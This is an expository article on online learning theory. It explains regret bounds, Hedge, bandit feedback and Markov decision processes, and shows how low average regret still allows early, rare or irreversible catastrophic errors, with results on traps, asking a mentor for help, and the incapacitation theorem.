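# Catastrophic and irreversible mistakes in online learning, and the limits of average-regret guarantees

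## What a regret guarantee promises

Online learning is a branch of machine learning theory that studies learners that must act while they are still learning. An online learner receives data one item at a time, commits to a prediction or action on each item, and only then finds out how good the choice was. Spam filtering, investment, online advertising and network routing all fit this description. In the more familiar kind of machine learning, a program fits a model to one set of data in a training phase, and the model stays fixed during testing and afterwards.

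Theorists judge such a learner by its regret, which is roughly how much worse it did than some reference rule would have done on the same data. The field's central results guarantee small regret without assuming that the data follow any fixed distribution. But regret is a total, so it can be small even when a few of the errors it counts are ruinous. The usual definition also does not account for the possibility that one mistake spoils everything that comes after it, as when a robotic car crashes and can no longer drive.

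### The repeated game

Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, introduce the setting with a gambler who keeps losing at the races and decides to let his friends bet for him. He has a fixed sum to stake on each race and must split it among the friends without knowing which of them will be luckiest. In general, the learner has N rules (friends, forecasting methods, treatment policies) and T rounds, where T is called the horizon. In each round the learner picks a rule, or spreads its stake over several. The environment then reveals the loss of every rule, a number between 0 and 1, and the learner bears the loss of the rule it picked. The losses are otherwise unrestricted. They may come from coin flips or a drifting market, and Freund and Schapire even allow an adversary who chooses them after seeing how the learner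 has divided its stake.

Under assumptions this weak nobody can promise a small total loss, since the environment might assign a loss of 1 to everything. What a learner can do is keep up with a comparator, the rule against which theorists measure it. The usual comparator is the best fixed rule in hindsight, meaning the single rule with the lowest total loss once all the rounds are over. Regret is then a subtraction:

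regret after T rounds = the learner's total loss − the comparator's total loss over the same T rounds

If the learner loses 30 over a hundred rounds and the best rule loses 22, the regret is 8 and the average regret, per round, is 0.08. Regret is sublinear when the total grows more slowly than T, so that the average goes to zero as the horizon gets longer. Regret that grows like the square root of T is an example: a horizon a hundred times longer brings ten times the regret, and a tenth of the average. The field calls a learner with this property "no-regret", which is a confusing name, because its total regret may well keep growing without limit. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, a textbook, states the condition as a limit: for every fixed comparator, regret divided by T must tend to zero or below. (Below is possible because a learner that changes its mind at the right moments can beat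 every fixed rule.)

Regret measures a learner's performance only relative to the available rules. If all ten rules are bad, a learner that matches the best of them has zero regret and still performs badly.

Orabona traces the idea of regret to the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1951 proposed measuring an action by how far it falls short of the best action for the true state of the world. Savage disliked the word "regret", which he found "charged with emotion", and the name seems to come from the mathematician John Milnor. In 1957 James Hannan applied the idea to repeated games and designed a randomised strategy whose average regret approaches zero as the game is repeated.

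### Hedge

The obvious strategy is to follow the leader, which means using whichever rule has done best so far in each round. This works very well in the game that Orabona opens with, where an adversary picks a secret number between 0 and 1 in each round and the learner's loss is the squared error of its guess. Guessing the average of all past numbers keeps regret below 4 + 4 ln T, about 59 after a million rounds, because one more number hardly moves the average of many. With a short list of rules, though, the leader can change abruptly and the strategy can fail badly. Suppose there are two rules, and the environment always gives a loss of 1 to the current leader and 0 to the other. The learner's total loss is T. The two rules' losses also add up to T, so the better rule loses at most T/2, and regret is at least T/2. The environment can do the same to any learner whose next choice is predictable.

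Hedge, the algorithm in Freund and Schapire's paper, chooses rules at random and changes their probabilities gradually. It keeps one weight per rule, all equal at the start. In each round it picks a rule to follow, with probability equal to that rule's share of the total weight. After seeing the losses, it multiplies each rule's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. A rule with loss 0 keeps its weight, and a loss of 1 multiplies the weight by e^(−η). Weights never reach zero, so a rule that starts badly and later does well can become likely to be chosen again.

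The proof that this works follows the sum of all the weights. In each round the sum shrinks by an amount that depends on the learner's own expected loss, because the learner's probabilities are just the weights' shares of the sum. A learner that loses heavily therefore ends up with a small sum. On the other hand the sum can never fall below the weight of the best rule, and that weight depends only on the best rule's total loss. Setting the two facts against each other gives

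expected regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The first term comes from not knowing at the start which rule is best, and it falls as η rises. The second comes from reacting to every passing loss, and it rises with η. The two terms are equal at η = √(8 ln N / T), which makes the bound √((T ln N)/2). The textbook *Machine Learning* (Seldin, 2025) derives a bound twice as large and leaves this tighter one as an exercise. Freund and Schapire's original bound, √(2T ln N) + ln N, is also about twice as large.

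With 10 rules and a million rounds, the bound is the square root of 1,000,000 × 2.303 / 2, or about 1,073, where 2.303 is the natural logarithm of 10. Whatever the environment does, the learner's expected total loss exceeds that of the best of the ten rules by at most 1,073, or 0.001 a round. The learning rate here is about 0.0043, so a single loss of 1 reduces a rule's weight by less than half a percent, and a rule has to fall about a thousand losses behind another before its weight drops to a seventieth of the other's. The bound grows slowly as rules are added, because it depends on N only through its logarithm. With a million rules instead of ten, it rises to about 2,628. Over a hundred rounds with ten rules, the bound is 10.7, or 0.107 a round, which is a weak guarantee if the good rules lose only 0.05 a round.

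No algorithm can do much better than Hedge in the worst case. If every loss is a fair coin flip, any learner expects to lose 500,000 in a million rounds, while the best of ten rules can be expected to finish about 770 lower by chance. Seldin cites a theorem that this gap approaches √((T ln N)/2) as T and N both grow, so Hedge is optimal in that limit. Freund and Schapire show that the bound is smaller in easier cases. If the learner knows beforehand that the best rule will lose at most L, then L can replace T. If the learner knows that one of the ten rules will never lose, expected regret is at most ln 10, about 2.3, over any horizon.

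These are bounds on expected regret, where the expectation runs over the learner's own random draws. A single run can come out worse.

### Partial feedback, lasting effects and endless rules

Hedge uses the loss of every rule in every round, including the rules it did not follow. An investor can observe all these losses because stock prices are public, but a doctor learns only how the patient fared on the treatment given. Theorists call the doctor's situation bandit feedback, after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". Under bandit feedback the learner has to explore, because it can find out how bad an action is only by taking it, perhaps many times. This adds modestly to regret. Seldin gives a bound of √(2TN ln N) for a bandit version of Hedge, about 6,800 for ten actions and a million rounds, which is still sublinear in the number of rounds. But the bound treats losses from exploration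 like any others, which is reasonable only if the learner can withstand each trial of a bad action.

In all of these games the learner's choice affects only its own loss. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model for situations where the choice also affects what happens next. At any moment the world is in some state, and that state and the learner's action together determine the reward (roughly, a loss with its sign reversed) and the probability of each possible next state. In Seldin's medical example, treating the same patient repeatedly is an MDP, but treating a series of different patients is not, because one patient's treatment does not change the next patient's condition. An MDP requires planning as well as estimation, because an action that earns a reward now may lead to a state where no action does.

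The bound for Hedge depends on ln N, where N is the number of rules, so it is useless for infinite classes, which include most interesting ones. For example, the rules that label a sensor reading "dangerous" when it lies above some cut-off between 0 and 1 form an infinite class, because there is one rule for every possible cut-off. Two measures of a class's richness replace N in such cases.

The VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) of a class of rules is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For cut-off rules it is 1, because a cut-off can be chosen to label any single reading safe or dangerous, but no cut-off labels a low reading dangerous and a higher one safe. When the data are independent draws from one distribution, a learner needs the class to have a finite VC dimension.

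The Littlestone dimension, the measure suited to online learning, is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner even when some rule in the class is always right. With 1,000 possible cut-offs, binary search limits the learner to nine mistakes, by a formula that Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, credit to Maass and Turán. When the cut-off can be any number from 0 to 1, the dimension is infinite. The adversary always presents a reading from the middle of the interval where the true cut-off may still lie, then contradicts the learner's answer, and the remaining interval can always be divided again. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) notes that sublinear regret is possible for a class exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. When it is infinite, an adversary can force regret of T/2, which is no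 better than guessing, a standard result stated in *Learning with Simulators* (2026).

So a class as simple as "above the line is dangerous" is easy to learn from random data but impossible to learn when an adversary chooses the inputs. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes and later uses an intermediate setting, where the adversary chooses only a distribution for each input and cannot concentrate it too heavily on any small region. In this setting, a finite VC dimension is again enough for learning.

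### A ceiling on losses and a shared sequence

Two features of the standard set-up look like bookkeeping and turn out to carry a good deal of weight once catastrophes are possible.

The guarantee assumes that every loss has a known upper limit. Freund and Schapire set it at 1 and correctly note that this loses no generality, because any bounded loss can be rescaled. But the bound rescales too. *From Many Models, One* (2025), a paper on macroeconomic forecasting, gives the general form, in which the range of the losses multiplies √((T ln N)/2), and the best learning rate shrinks in proportion as the range grows. If one error in the ten-rule example could cause a loss of 1,000 instead of 1, the bound would rise from 1,073 to about 1.07 million, more than the learner could lose through a million ordinary errors. If the worst loss has no finite limit, this bound guarantees nothing.

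The other feature is that learner and comparator face the same sequence of situations. Seldin describes the losses as a table with one row per rule and one column per round, which the environment fills in before play starts. The learner and the comparator are both scored from this table, and neither one's choices can change later columns. This is about right for the weather or a small investor. The same calculation still works when the environment reacts to the learner, but the comparator's score is then the loss of its action in each round given the history that the learner produced, not the history its own actions would have produced.

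Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, use a small example to show that a learner can have zero regret after a disastrous mistake. Every loss is 0 unless the learner takes a particular action in the first round, in which case every action has a loss of 1 in every later round. A learner that starts with that action loses 999,999 over a million rounds, but its regret is zero because every alternative would have had the same loss in each round. They point out that an algorithm could even achieve low regret by seeking out such actions, thereby "learning how to make its competitors look bad". Their alternative, policy regret, compares the learner's loss with what it would have lost by playing another action from the beginning. In the example that is 0, so the policy regret is 999,999.

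The criticism has held up. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) still explains that ordinary regret assumes the opponent would have behaved the same way whatever the learner did. Arora and colleagues did find a case where the damage is limited. If the environment's reactions depend only on the learner's last few actions, a learner can hold each choice for a block of rounds so that the effects of earlier choices fade. This turns an ordinary sublinear guarantee into a somewhat weaker one on policy regret. The method doesn't help in an environment with a trap, a state that forces regret to grow in proportion to T once the learner has entered it, because the effects of that mistake don't fade.

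Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that catastrophe is impossible in the standard model because rewards are bounded and the agent and the best policy face the same states. For MDPs, they let the agent and its comparator start from the same state but then follow their own sequences of states, so reaching a worse state counts against the agent.

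A catastrophe is an error that later good performance cannot make up for. Responses to the possibility of one differ mostly in which part of this set-up they change. Some keep average regret but use it only where no single decision matters much. Others assign the catastrophe a finite loss and add it to the ordinary losses, or bound the probability of a very bad run instead of the expected result. Harm can also be tracked separately, either as a running total that good rounds cannot offset or with a fixed limit, possibly zero, on the number of failures the learner may cause. Other responses let the learner abstain when it is unsure, or ask a mentor, a person or system that knows which action to take.

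## Why low average regret allows early and rare disasters

A regret bound limits a sum, which doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Suppose one of the rules never loses anything, and a learner also loses nothing except in a few rounds, where it suffers the maximum loss of 1. Its regret is the number of those rounds. If that number grows more slowly than the horizon T, average regret goes to zero and the learner counts as no-regret, no matter which rounds they are.

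### Early errors and rare errors

The errors can all come at the start. A learner that makes a maximal error in each of the first √T rounds, and none afterwards, has a regret of √T. Over a million rounds, that is a thousand disasters in a row followed by 999,000 perfect rounds, with an average regret of 0.001. Hedge's regret bound for ten rules over a million rounds is 1,073, so this learner's regret of 1,000 is within it.

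Average regret can also be low when errors become rarer but never stop. If a learner errs in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it makes 20 errors in the first million rounds, for an average regret of 0.00002. It does very well by the usual standard, but if each error is a disaster, another always arrives by the time the run has doubled in length.

Both patterns are constructed examples, but good bandit algorithms behave similarly. *Explore First, Exploit Next* (Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz, 2016) proves that the regret of any reasonable strategy grows almost in proportion to T at first, because the learner cannot yet tell the actions apart and tries them all about equally often. Regret grows as slowly as ln T only in a final phase, which an application with many actions may never reach.

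Rare errors continue even in the final phase. A classical result, which Garivier and colleagues re-derive in a few lines, sets a minimum on how often a learner must return to an inferior action if its regret is to stay low on every bandit problem. Take an action that succeeds 10% of the time when the best one succeeds 90% of the time. The minimum is about 0.57 ln T, or 8 tries in a million rounds and 16 in a trillion. (It holds only in the limit, and real algorithms can stay below it for a long time.)

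Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, explain why a learner with sublinear expected regret on every bandit problem has to try every action infinitely often. This includes dangerous actions. Suppose a learner abandons an action for good after a run of bad results. In another bandit problem, that action is the best one, but the same bad results can still occur with small probability. On that problem the learner sometimes gives up the best action forever, so its expected regret grows in proportion to T.

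Their example is drug treatment, where it matters a great deal whether a given total regret comes from a few severe complications or many minor side effects. Regret does not distinguish the two, and an algorithm with optimal regret could still give infinitely many patients the worst possible treatment. *No-regret Exploration in Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2019) acknowledges the same gap in its own regret bound and adds a separate bound on the number of bad episodes, though that number may also keep growing slowly with the length of the run.

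Constant regret is a stronger guarantee, under which total regret stays below a fixed number however long the run. For example, the binary-search learner makes at most nine mistakes over 1,000 possible cut-offs. *Online Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems with Large Uncertainty* (2021) describes a robot controller with a limit on the number of time steps spent off the intended path. That limit depends on how uncertain the robot's mechanics are, not on how long it runs. *Achieving Constant Regret in Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2024) argues that people already expect a learning agent to make a bounded number of mistakes over an indefinite run. A fixed limit on mistakes implies no-regret, but, as *No-Regret Language Generation* (2026) points out, the reverse need not hold.

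Constant regret rules out an endless series of rare errors, but not early ones. A limit of nine errors is not much use if a single error is a catastrophe.

### The chance of surviving the whole run

In practice a risky action usually brings a chance of catastrophe, not a certainty. Write p for the probability of a catastrophe in a given round, provided that none has happened before. The learner escapes that round with probability 1 − p, and its chance of getting through all T rounds is the product of the chances of escape:

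survival = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_T)

The formula holds even if the rounds are not independent, because each factor is conditional on the learner having survived so far. Plaut and colleagues use this product as the learner's objective instead of the usual sum of payoffs. They compare the learner with a mentor and define regret as the mentor's chance of survival minus the learner's.

Ordinary regret, by contrast, is the sum of the learner's risks if the loss in each round is the probability of catastrophe and the mentor runs no risk. Over 10,000 rounds with a risk of 1 in 100 per round, the total is 100 and the average is only 0.01. The total is within Hedge's guarantee of about 107 for ten rules over that horizon, but the chance of survival is 0.99 to the power 10,000, or about 2 in 10^44. With a risk of 1 in 10,000 per round, average regret is 0.0001 and the chance of survival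 is 37%. It reaches 99% only when the risk falls to 1 in a million per round.

These three risks equal 1/√T, 1/T and 1/T^1.5 when T is 10,000, so they also show what happens as the horizon grows.

| Risk in each round | Risk at T = 10,000 | Survival | Risk at T = 1,000,000 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√T | 1 in 100 | 2 in 10^44 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 in 10^435 |
| 1/T | 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 1 in a million | 37% |
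| 1/T^1.5 | 1 in a million | 99% | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

In the top row the total risk is √T, which is sublinear. As the horizon grows, average regret falls by a factor of ten, but the chance of survival gets far worse. In the middle row the total is always 1, so regret is constant, and the learner probably does not survive, whatever the length of the run. The total shrinks only in the bottom row, from 0.01 to 0.001.

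The chance of at least one catastrophe is at most the total risk, which is the sum of the separate chances, so the chance of survival is at least 1 minus the total risk. It is also at most e^(−total risk), because 1 − p is never more than e^(−p). The chance of survival therefore approaches 1 exactly when the total risk approaches 0, however the learner spreads that risk over the run. A learner that takes a 50% chance of catastrophe in each of twenty rounds out of a million has an average regret of 0.00001 and about a one-in-a-million chance of survival.

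So safety over a whole run requires subconstant regret, meaning that total regret, not just average regret, goes to zero as the horizon gets longer. Plaut and colleagues require this for the product and prove that their algorithm also achieves it for the ordinary sum. In a later paper, they interpret the sum as the total irreversible damage, which suits cases where harm builds up bit by bit.

Even a separate limit on each round's shortfall may not prevent early disasters. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) worried that the usual measures let an algorithm choose an arbitrarily bad policy in some late round. In *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, they proposed a guarantee that keeps the learner's shortfall in round t, with high probability, below a limit that shrinks as t grows. Algorithms that permanently discard an action once the data show it to be inferior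 can achieve this guarantee, which excludes rare late disasters. But Liu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can make the limit shrink faster than about 1/√t on every bandit problem. If the shortfalls are risks of catastrophe, a limit of 1/√t allows a total risk of about 2√T, or 199 over 10,000 rounds, with the highest risk allowed in the earliest rounds.

### How total risk can fall when the horizon grows

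Subconstant regret means that total regret goes to zero as the horizon grows, across separate runs of different lengths. Within a single run, the learner's total regret against a mentor who takes no risks can never fall, because every round adds zero or more. For the total to be smaller in longer runs, a learner with a longer run ahead of it has to take smaller risks from the first round on. Similarly, an airline that wants to fly a plane twice as many times and still lower the chance that it ever crashes has to make every flight more than twice as safe, including the first.

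This requires the learner's settings to depend on T, the number of rounds. The algorithm in the later paper by Plaut and colleagues asks the mentor for help in unfamiliar situations, and what counts as unfamiliar depends on T. When a single number describes the situation, the learner acts on its own only if it has already asked about a situation within 1/√T of the present one. That distance is 0.01 for 10,000 rounds and 0.001 for a million.

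Plaut and colleagues mention that the learner does not have to know T, because it can guess a horizon and restart with twice the guess whenever the run outlasts it. This works for sublinear regret, but it cannot make total risk go to zero, because restarting does not undo the risk from earlier stages. In an open-ended run, total risk can at best level off at a constant above zero, which the learner can make small by starting with a very long first guess.

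### Geometric means and logarithms

Earlier work also multiplied payoffs, but with weaker guarantees. In *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Barman, Khan and colleagues (2022) treat each round as a different person, such as a patient in a clinical trial. They score the learner by the geometric mean of these people's expected rewards, which is the T-th root of the product of all T expected rewards. They do this for fairness, because an ordinary average can be high even if the trial tested its drugs carelessly on the first patients. They call the gap between the best action's expected reward and this geometric mean "Nash regret".

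Nash regret is never smaller than average regret, and it can be much larger. Barman and colleagues construct a case with two actions, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that almost never gives a reward. UCB, a standard algorithm with low average regret, tries the bad action at least log T times in T rounds, and its Nash regret is at least 1 − 1/T, almost the maximum. Their algorithm achieves a Nash regret of order √(k log T / T), where k is the number of actions.

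But taking the T-th root of the product turns the chance of surviving the whole run into a per-round average. If the learner has a 99% chance of escape in every round, the geometric mean is 99% for a run of any length and Nash regret is 0.01, yet the chance of surviving 10,000 rounds is about 2 in 10^44. As Plaut and colleagues observe, the bounds of Barman and colleagues imply only that the average chance of catastrophe goes to zero.

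This measure's second weakness is that it averages over the learner's random choices before it multiplies. With ten actions and a million rounds, the simplest version of the algorithm begins by picking actions at random for about 124,000 rounds. Suppose nine of the actions are safe and the tenth is certain to cause a catastrophe. Each random round then counts as a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If the learner makes no mistakes after the random phase, the geometric mean over the million rounds is about 0.987, even though on any actual run it will have picked the tenth action about 12,000 times.

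Ghosh (2026), in *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits*, raises this objection because the patients in a trial live through one irreversible sequence of treatments, not an average over many. Ghosh therefore takes the geometric mean along each run and then averages across runs. Choosing an action with an expected reward of zero even once makes that run's geometric mean zero, and Ghosh proves that no algorithm that tries every action can learn under this measure if such actions may exist. If every action's expected reward is above some floor, Ghosh's algorithm matches the earlier rate up to logarithmic factors. The measure accounts for actions that are sure to be catastrophic but not for small risks that accumulate, because a steady 1% risk still scores 0.01.

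Another approach is to take logarithms, which turn a product into a sum. Online learning has well-established regret bounds for sums of logarithms, but Plaut and colleagues note that these are still sublinear. If the logarithms differ by R, the learner's product is e^(−R) times the comparator's. If R is ln T, which is tiny by the usual standard, then after T = 10,000 rounds the learner's product is one ten-thousandth of the comparator's. An investor might not mind this, because a strategy that earns 1% per round multiplies its money by about 10^43 in that time, and a ten-thousandth of that is still a large gain. But a chance of survival cannot exceed 1, so a ten-thousandth of the mentor's chance is at most 1 in 10,000. The later paper by Plaut and colleagues states regret in logarithms but requires the total difference to go to zero, so that the learner's chance of survival approaches the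 mentor's.

### What low average regret does establish

Low average regret still limits how often a learner goes wrong. In a bandit problem, expected regret is the expected number of times the learner takes each action, multiplied by how much worse that action is than the best one, and summed over all actions. An expected regret of 1,073 therefore allows at most 1,073 expected uses of an action that is worse by 1, or 2,146 of one that is worse by a half. If average regret goes to zero as the horizon grows, so does the expected share of rounds with errors of any given size. The limit is looser when an adversary chooses the losses, because rounds in which the learner beats the comparator can offset rounds in which it does worse.

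Low average regret is most of what a user could want if every error is small and the learner can make up for it later. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that small regret does not guarantee a useful solution, but says many low-regret algorithms are powerful in practice.

Regret can still be a useful measure of safety. If each round's loss is the chance of catastrophe in that round and the comparator is safe, a total regret of R guarantees a survival chance of at least 1 − R. That is 99% when R = 0.01, but the bound is meaningless when R = 1,073.

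## Why regret grows linearly when a mistake cannot be undone

A disaster that loses the learner one round's reward adds at most 1 to its regret, so average regret can stay small despite many of them. A disaster that also takes away the reward of every later round can add regret in each of those rounds. If the environment may contain such a disaster, no learner can guarantee sublinear regret.

### Heaven or Hell

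The proof needs only two possible worlds and one decision. The learner starts in a state with two actions, and the first round gives no reward. In the first world, action 1 leads to Heaven, where every later round gives a reward of 1 whatever the learner does, and action 2 leads to Hell, where every later round gives 0. In the second world, the effects of the two actions are swapped. Plaut and colleagues use this "Heaven or Hell" problem to explain why learning in a general MDP is hopeless without further assumptions.

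In either world the best policy goes straight to Heaven and collects T − 1 over T rounds. Suppose the learner takes action 1 with probability q. It has no observations yet, so q is the same in both worlds, and its expected regret is

first world: (1 − q) × (T − 1)

second world: q × (T − 1)

These two expected regrets add up to T − 1, so at least one of them is (T − 1)/2 or more. The learner minimizes the larger one by flipping a coin, which gives exactly (T − 1)/2 in both worlds, or about 500,000 over a million rounds. Average regret therefore stays near 1/2 no matter how long the run is. If there are ten actions and only one leads to Heaven, the learner must take at least one of them with probability at most 1/10. In the world where that action is the good one, expected regret is at least 0.9 × (T − 1).

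The learner finds out which world it is in only after its first choice, when it can no longer undo a mistake. In a bandit problem with the same rewards, a wrong first choice would add 1 to the learner's regret, and the learner would then switch. Even if a hint makes the first guess right 99% of the time, expected regret is still 0.01 × (T − 1), which is linear in T. For regret to be sublinear, the probability of a wrong guess must go to zero as T grows.

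*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a variant in which the learner can do well by staying where it is. One action keeps it in the starting state with a reward of 1 each time, and the other sends it to a state where the reward is always 0. A second environment swaps the two actions, and every algorithm has linear regret in at least one of the two environments. Only the first round is dangerous, because a learner still in the starting state afterward knows which action to repeat.

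A small change to the rewards makes the danger permanent. Let staying always pay 1/2, and let leaving lead either to Heaven or to Hell. (The round in which the learner leaves also pays 1/2.) Staying looks the same in both worlds, so the learner cannot find out which one it is in without leaving. Let N be the expected number of rounds spent on the other side, which must also be the same in both worlds. If Hell is there, the best policy stays put, and the learner's regret is N/2. If Heaven is there, the best policy leaves at once, and the learner's regret is (T − 1 − N)/2. The two add up to (T − 1)/2, so one of them is at least (T − 1)/4, or about 250,000 over a million rounds. Waiting longer before leaving lowers the regret if Hell is there, but raises it by the same amount if Heaven is there.

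A learner that never leaves has no regret if the door leads to Hell, but regret of (T − 1)/2 if it leads to Heaven. Caution can therefore also produce linear regret, because regret measures both missing Heaven and entering Hell as lost reward. Someone who mainly wants to stay out of Hell might readily accept that regret.

### Optimism and random exploration

Standard algorithms soon try untested actions, even ones that may be irreversible. Many of them follow a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty, under which the learner acts as if the best possibility it hasn't ruled out is true. The usual reference point is UCRL2, from *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010), which works in episodes. At the start of each episode, it forms the set of all MDPs that are statistically plausible given the observations so far, picks the one with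 the highest achievable long-run reward, and computes a policy that is close to optimal for that MDP. It follows this policy until it has used some action in some state as often during the episode as in all earlier episodes together, then starts a new episode.

The plausible MDPs include one in which an untried exit leads to Heaven. Once the learner has enough data to tell that staying yields less than the maximum reward, leaving looks better, so an optimistic learner leaves. This policy works very well when the learner can come back.

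Random exploration also leads the learner into Hell. Suppose the learner picks between the two actions at random in 1% of rounds and otherwise stays. It then enters Hell with probability 0.5% per round, and its chance of still being outside after 1,000 rounds is about 0.7%. Exploring less often over time doesn't prevent this. If the learner explores with probability 1/t in round t, its chance of still being outside after a million rounds is about 1 in 1,800. Kosoy observes that algorithms designed for sublinear regret on sufficiently general classes of environments, under measures that don't penalize entering traps, eventually enter every trap they encounter.

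### The incapacitation theorem

Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker goal than low regret. It requires only that the learner eventually does as well as anyone could from the position it has reached, even if it ruined a better position earlier. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that an agent that meets even this goal in every environment will, under one assumption, end up either destroyed or incapacitated.

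Their environments are more general than MDPs. Observations and rewards may depend on the entire history, nothing ever restarts, and the probabilities need only be computable. The value of a policy is its expected future reward, discounted over time and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the gap between the best achievable value and its own value shrinks to zero with probability 1. The extra assumption, called No Heaven, is that no course of action in the true environment has a value that approaches 1, which rules out endless near-maximal rewards.

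By the theorem, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible when no recognisable, recurring situation remains from which some fixed behaviour would cause it with at least some fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues apply this to the agent's destruction, and an agent that can no longer bring about its own destruction counts as incapacitated.

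The proof rests on a lemma called "Try Everything", which resembles the reason a no-regret bandit learner cannot abandon an action for good. Suppose the agent presses a certain button five times and never again, although it keeps getting the chance. Imagine an otherwise identical environment in which the sixth press brings maximal reward forever. The agent never makes the sixth press, so its experience is the same in both environments. But in the imagined environment it repeatedly passes up a value of 1, while its own value stays below 1 by the No Heaven assumption. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the premise. The same argument works for any finite number of presses, so the agent must press the button infinitely often. If each press has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it is certain to be destroyed in the long run.

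Cohen and colleagues also prove a version for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, whose gap from optimal performance needs to vanish only on average over time. Either such an agent is destroyed, or destruction stops being available in any situation that recurs in a positive fraction of rounds. The lemma includes the No Heaven assumption because an agent already sure of near-maximal rewards could stop exploring. The three best-known agents with such guarantees explore enough to satisfy the lemma even without that assumption.

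The premise is demanding, though, because the agent must do well with certainty in every computable environment, including the absurd one where the sixth press brings paradise. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and was bothered that he could never test this safely. Most people decide that the experiment isn't worth it. A Bayesian agent, which weighs environments by their probability, can do the same. Cohen and colleagues give an example with one action that always pays 1/2 and another that pays nothing until some unknown round and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a 50% probability that the second action never pays. With a discount factor of 0.9 (a reward one round later counts 10% less), trying the second action once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for staying with the first, so it is worthwhile.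 If the agent tries it around round 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it never pays rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops exploring. If the second action starts to pay in round 5,000, the agent never finds out, and so it isn't asymptotically optimal.

The theorem also puts no limit on when the destruction happens, so it could come after an extremely long time. The definition of "incapacitated" is broader than the word suggests, since it includes an agent that has settled somewhere nothing can hurt it. Cohen and colleagues concede that a chess program unable to destroy itself is hardly incapacitated, but they argue that an advanced agent acting in the real world could become unable to destroy itself only by losing a great deal of ability. They note that mental hospitals recognize that even pens give people the capacity to destroy themselves.

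### Bounds that rule out traps

The many sublinear regret bounds for MDPs avoid this impossibility by restricting the class of MDPs according to which states a learner can reach from which others. In a communicating MDP, the learner can get from any state to any other. A weakly communicating MDP may also contain some states that the learner eventually leaves for good whatever it does, such as those in a start-up phase. Multichain MDPs are the general case, in which the learner may settle in one of several regions and be unable to reach the others.

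In a communicating or weakly communicating MDP, the best long-run average reward per round is the same from every starting state, so no single action can lower it. In a multichain MDP, it can depend on the starting state. In the Heaven or Hell example, it is 1 from Heaven and 0 from Hell.

The bound for UCRL2 depends on a quantity that Jaksch and colleagues call the diameter, D. For each pair of states, take the expected number of steps from one to the other under the fastest policy. The diameter is the largest of these numbers. With probability at least 1 − δ, for any chosen δ, the regret of UCRL2 in an MDP with S states and A actions is at most

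34 × D × S × √(A × T × ln(T/δ))

The bound depends on the diameter D because exploring may take the learner into a bad part of the MDP, and getting back may take D steps. If there is a trap, there is no way back, so D is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The bound is also weak when D is finite but large. It is useful only once it drops below T, the most a learner can lose. With ten states, four actions, δ = 1% and a diameter of 20, that happens after about 5 billion rounds. If one state takes 10,000 steps to leave, it happens after about 1.8 quadrillion.

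The constant 34 is probably larger than necessary, but some dependence on D is unavoidable. Jaksch and colleagues prove that for any algorithm there is an MDP with diameter D on which the expected regret is at least 0.015 × √(DSAT), provided that T is at least DSA and that S, A and D are not too small. Substituting the largest allowed diameter, T/(SA), gives 0.015 × T. Regret can therefore grow linearly even when every state can be escaped, if the time needed to escape grows in proportion to the length of the run. For example, with ten states, ten actions and a million rounds, a diameter of 10,000 gives a lower bound of 15,000 on the expected regret.

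Bartlett and Tewari (2012), in *REGAL*, extended the theory to weakly communicating MDPs, where the diameter may be infinite. They state that regret guarantees under the usual criterion are impossible for general MDPs, since the learner might enter a state from which it cannot reach the best ones. They replace the diameter with the span, which is roughly the most that the starting state can change an optimal policy's total reward. In one of their examples, the learner can move from a state that gives slightly less than 1 reward per round to a state that gives 1 forever, but cannot move back. The diameter is infinite because the learner cannot return, but the span can be small because an optimal policy never needs to. An irreversible move therefore does not harm regret when it leads to a better state. In a bad state that the learner cannot leave, the lost reward grows with every round, so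 no finite span can bound it.

*Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) addresses states that can be described but that the learner can never reach, although its title suggests a way past this limit. It presents TUCRL, an algorithm with sublinear regret that also covers multichain MDPs. In the video game Breakout, for example, a wall of bricks with a hole in the middle is a valid picture, but no sequence of moves produces it from a full wall. An optimistic learner assumes there are large rewards in such a state and keeps trying to reach it, which gives linear regret. TUCRL rules out a move to an unvisited state once it has tried the action enough times without the move happening. After a million rounds in an MDP with 100 state-action pairs, that takes about 100 tries.

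However, the bound holds only if the learner can return to the start from every state it can reach. The multichain MDPs that TUCRL handles may contain other regions, but the learner can never enter them. The bound therefore does not cover traps, which the learner can enter but cannot leave. The TUCRL paper also identified a major flaw in the proof for one of the algorithms in *REGAL*, the one meant to work without advance knowledge of the span.

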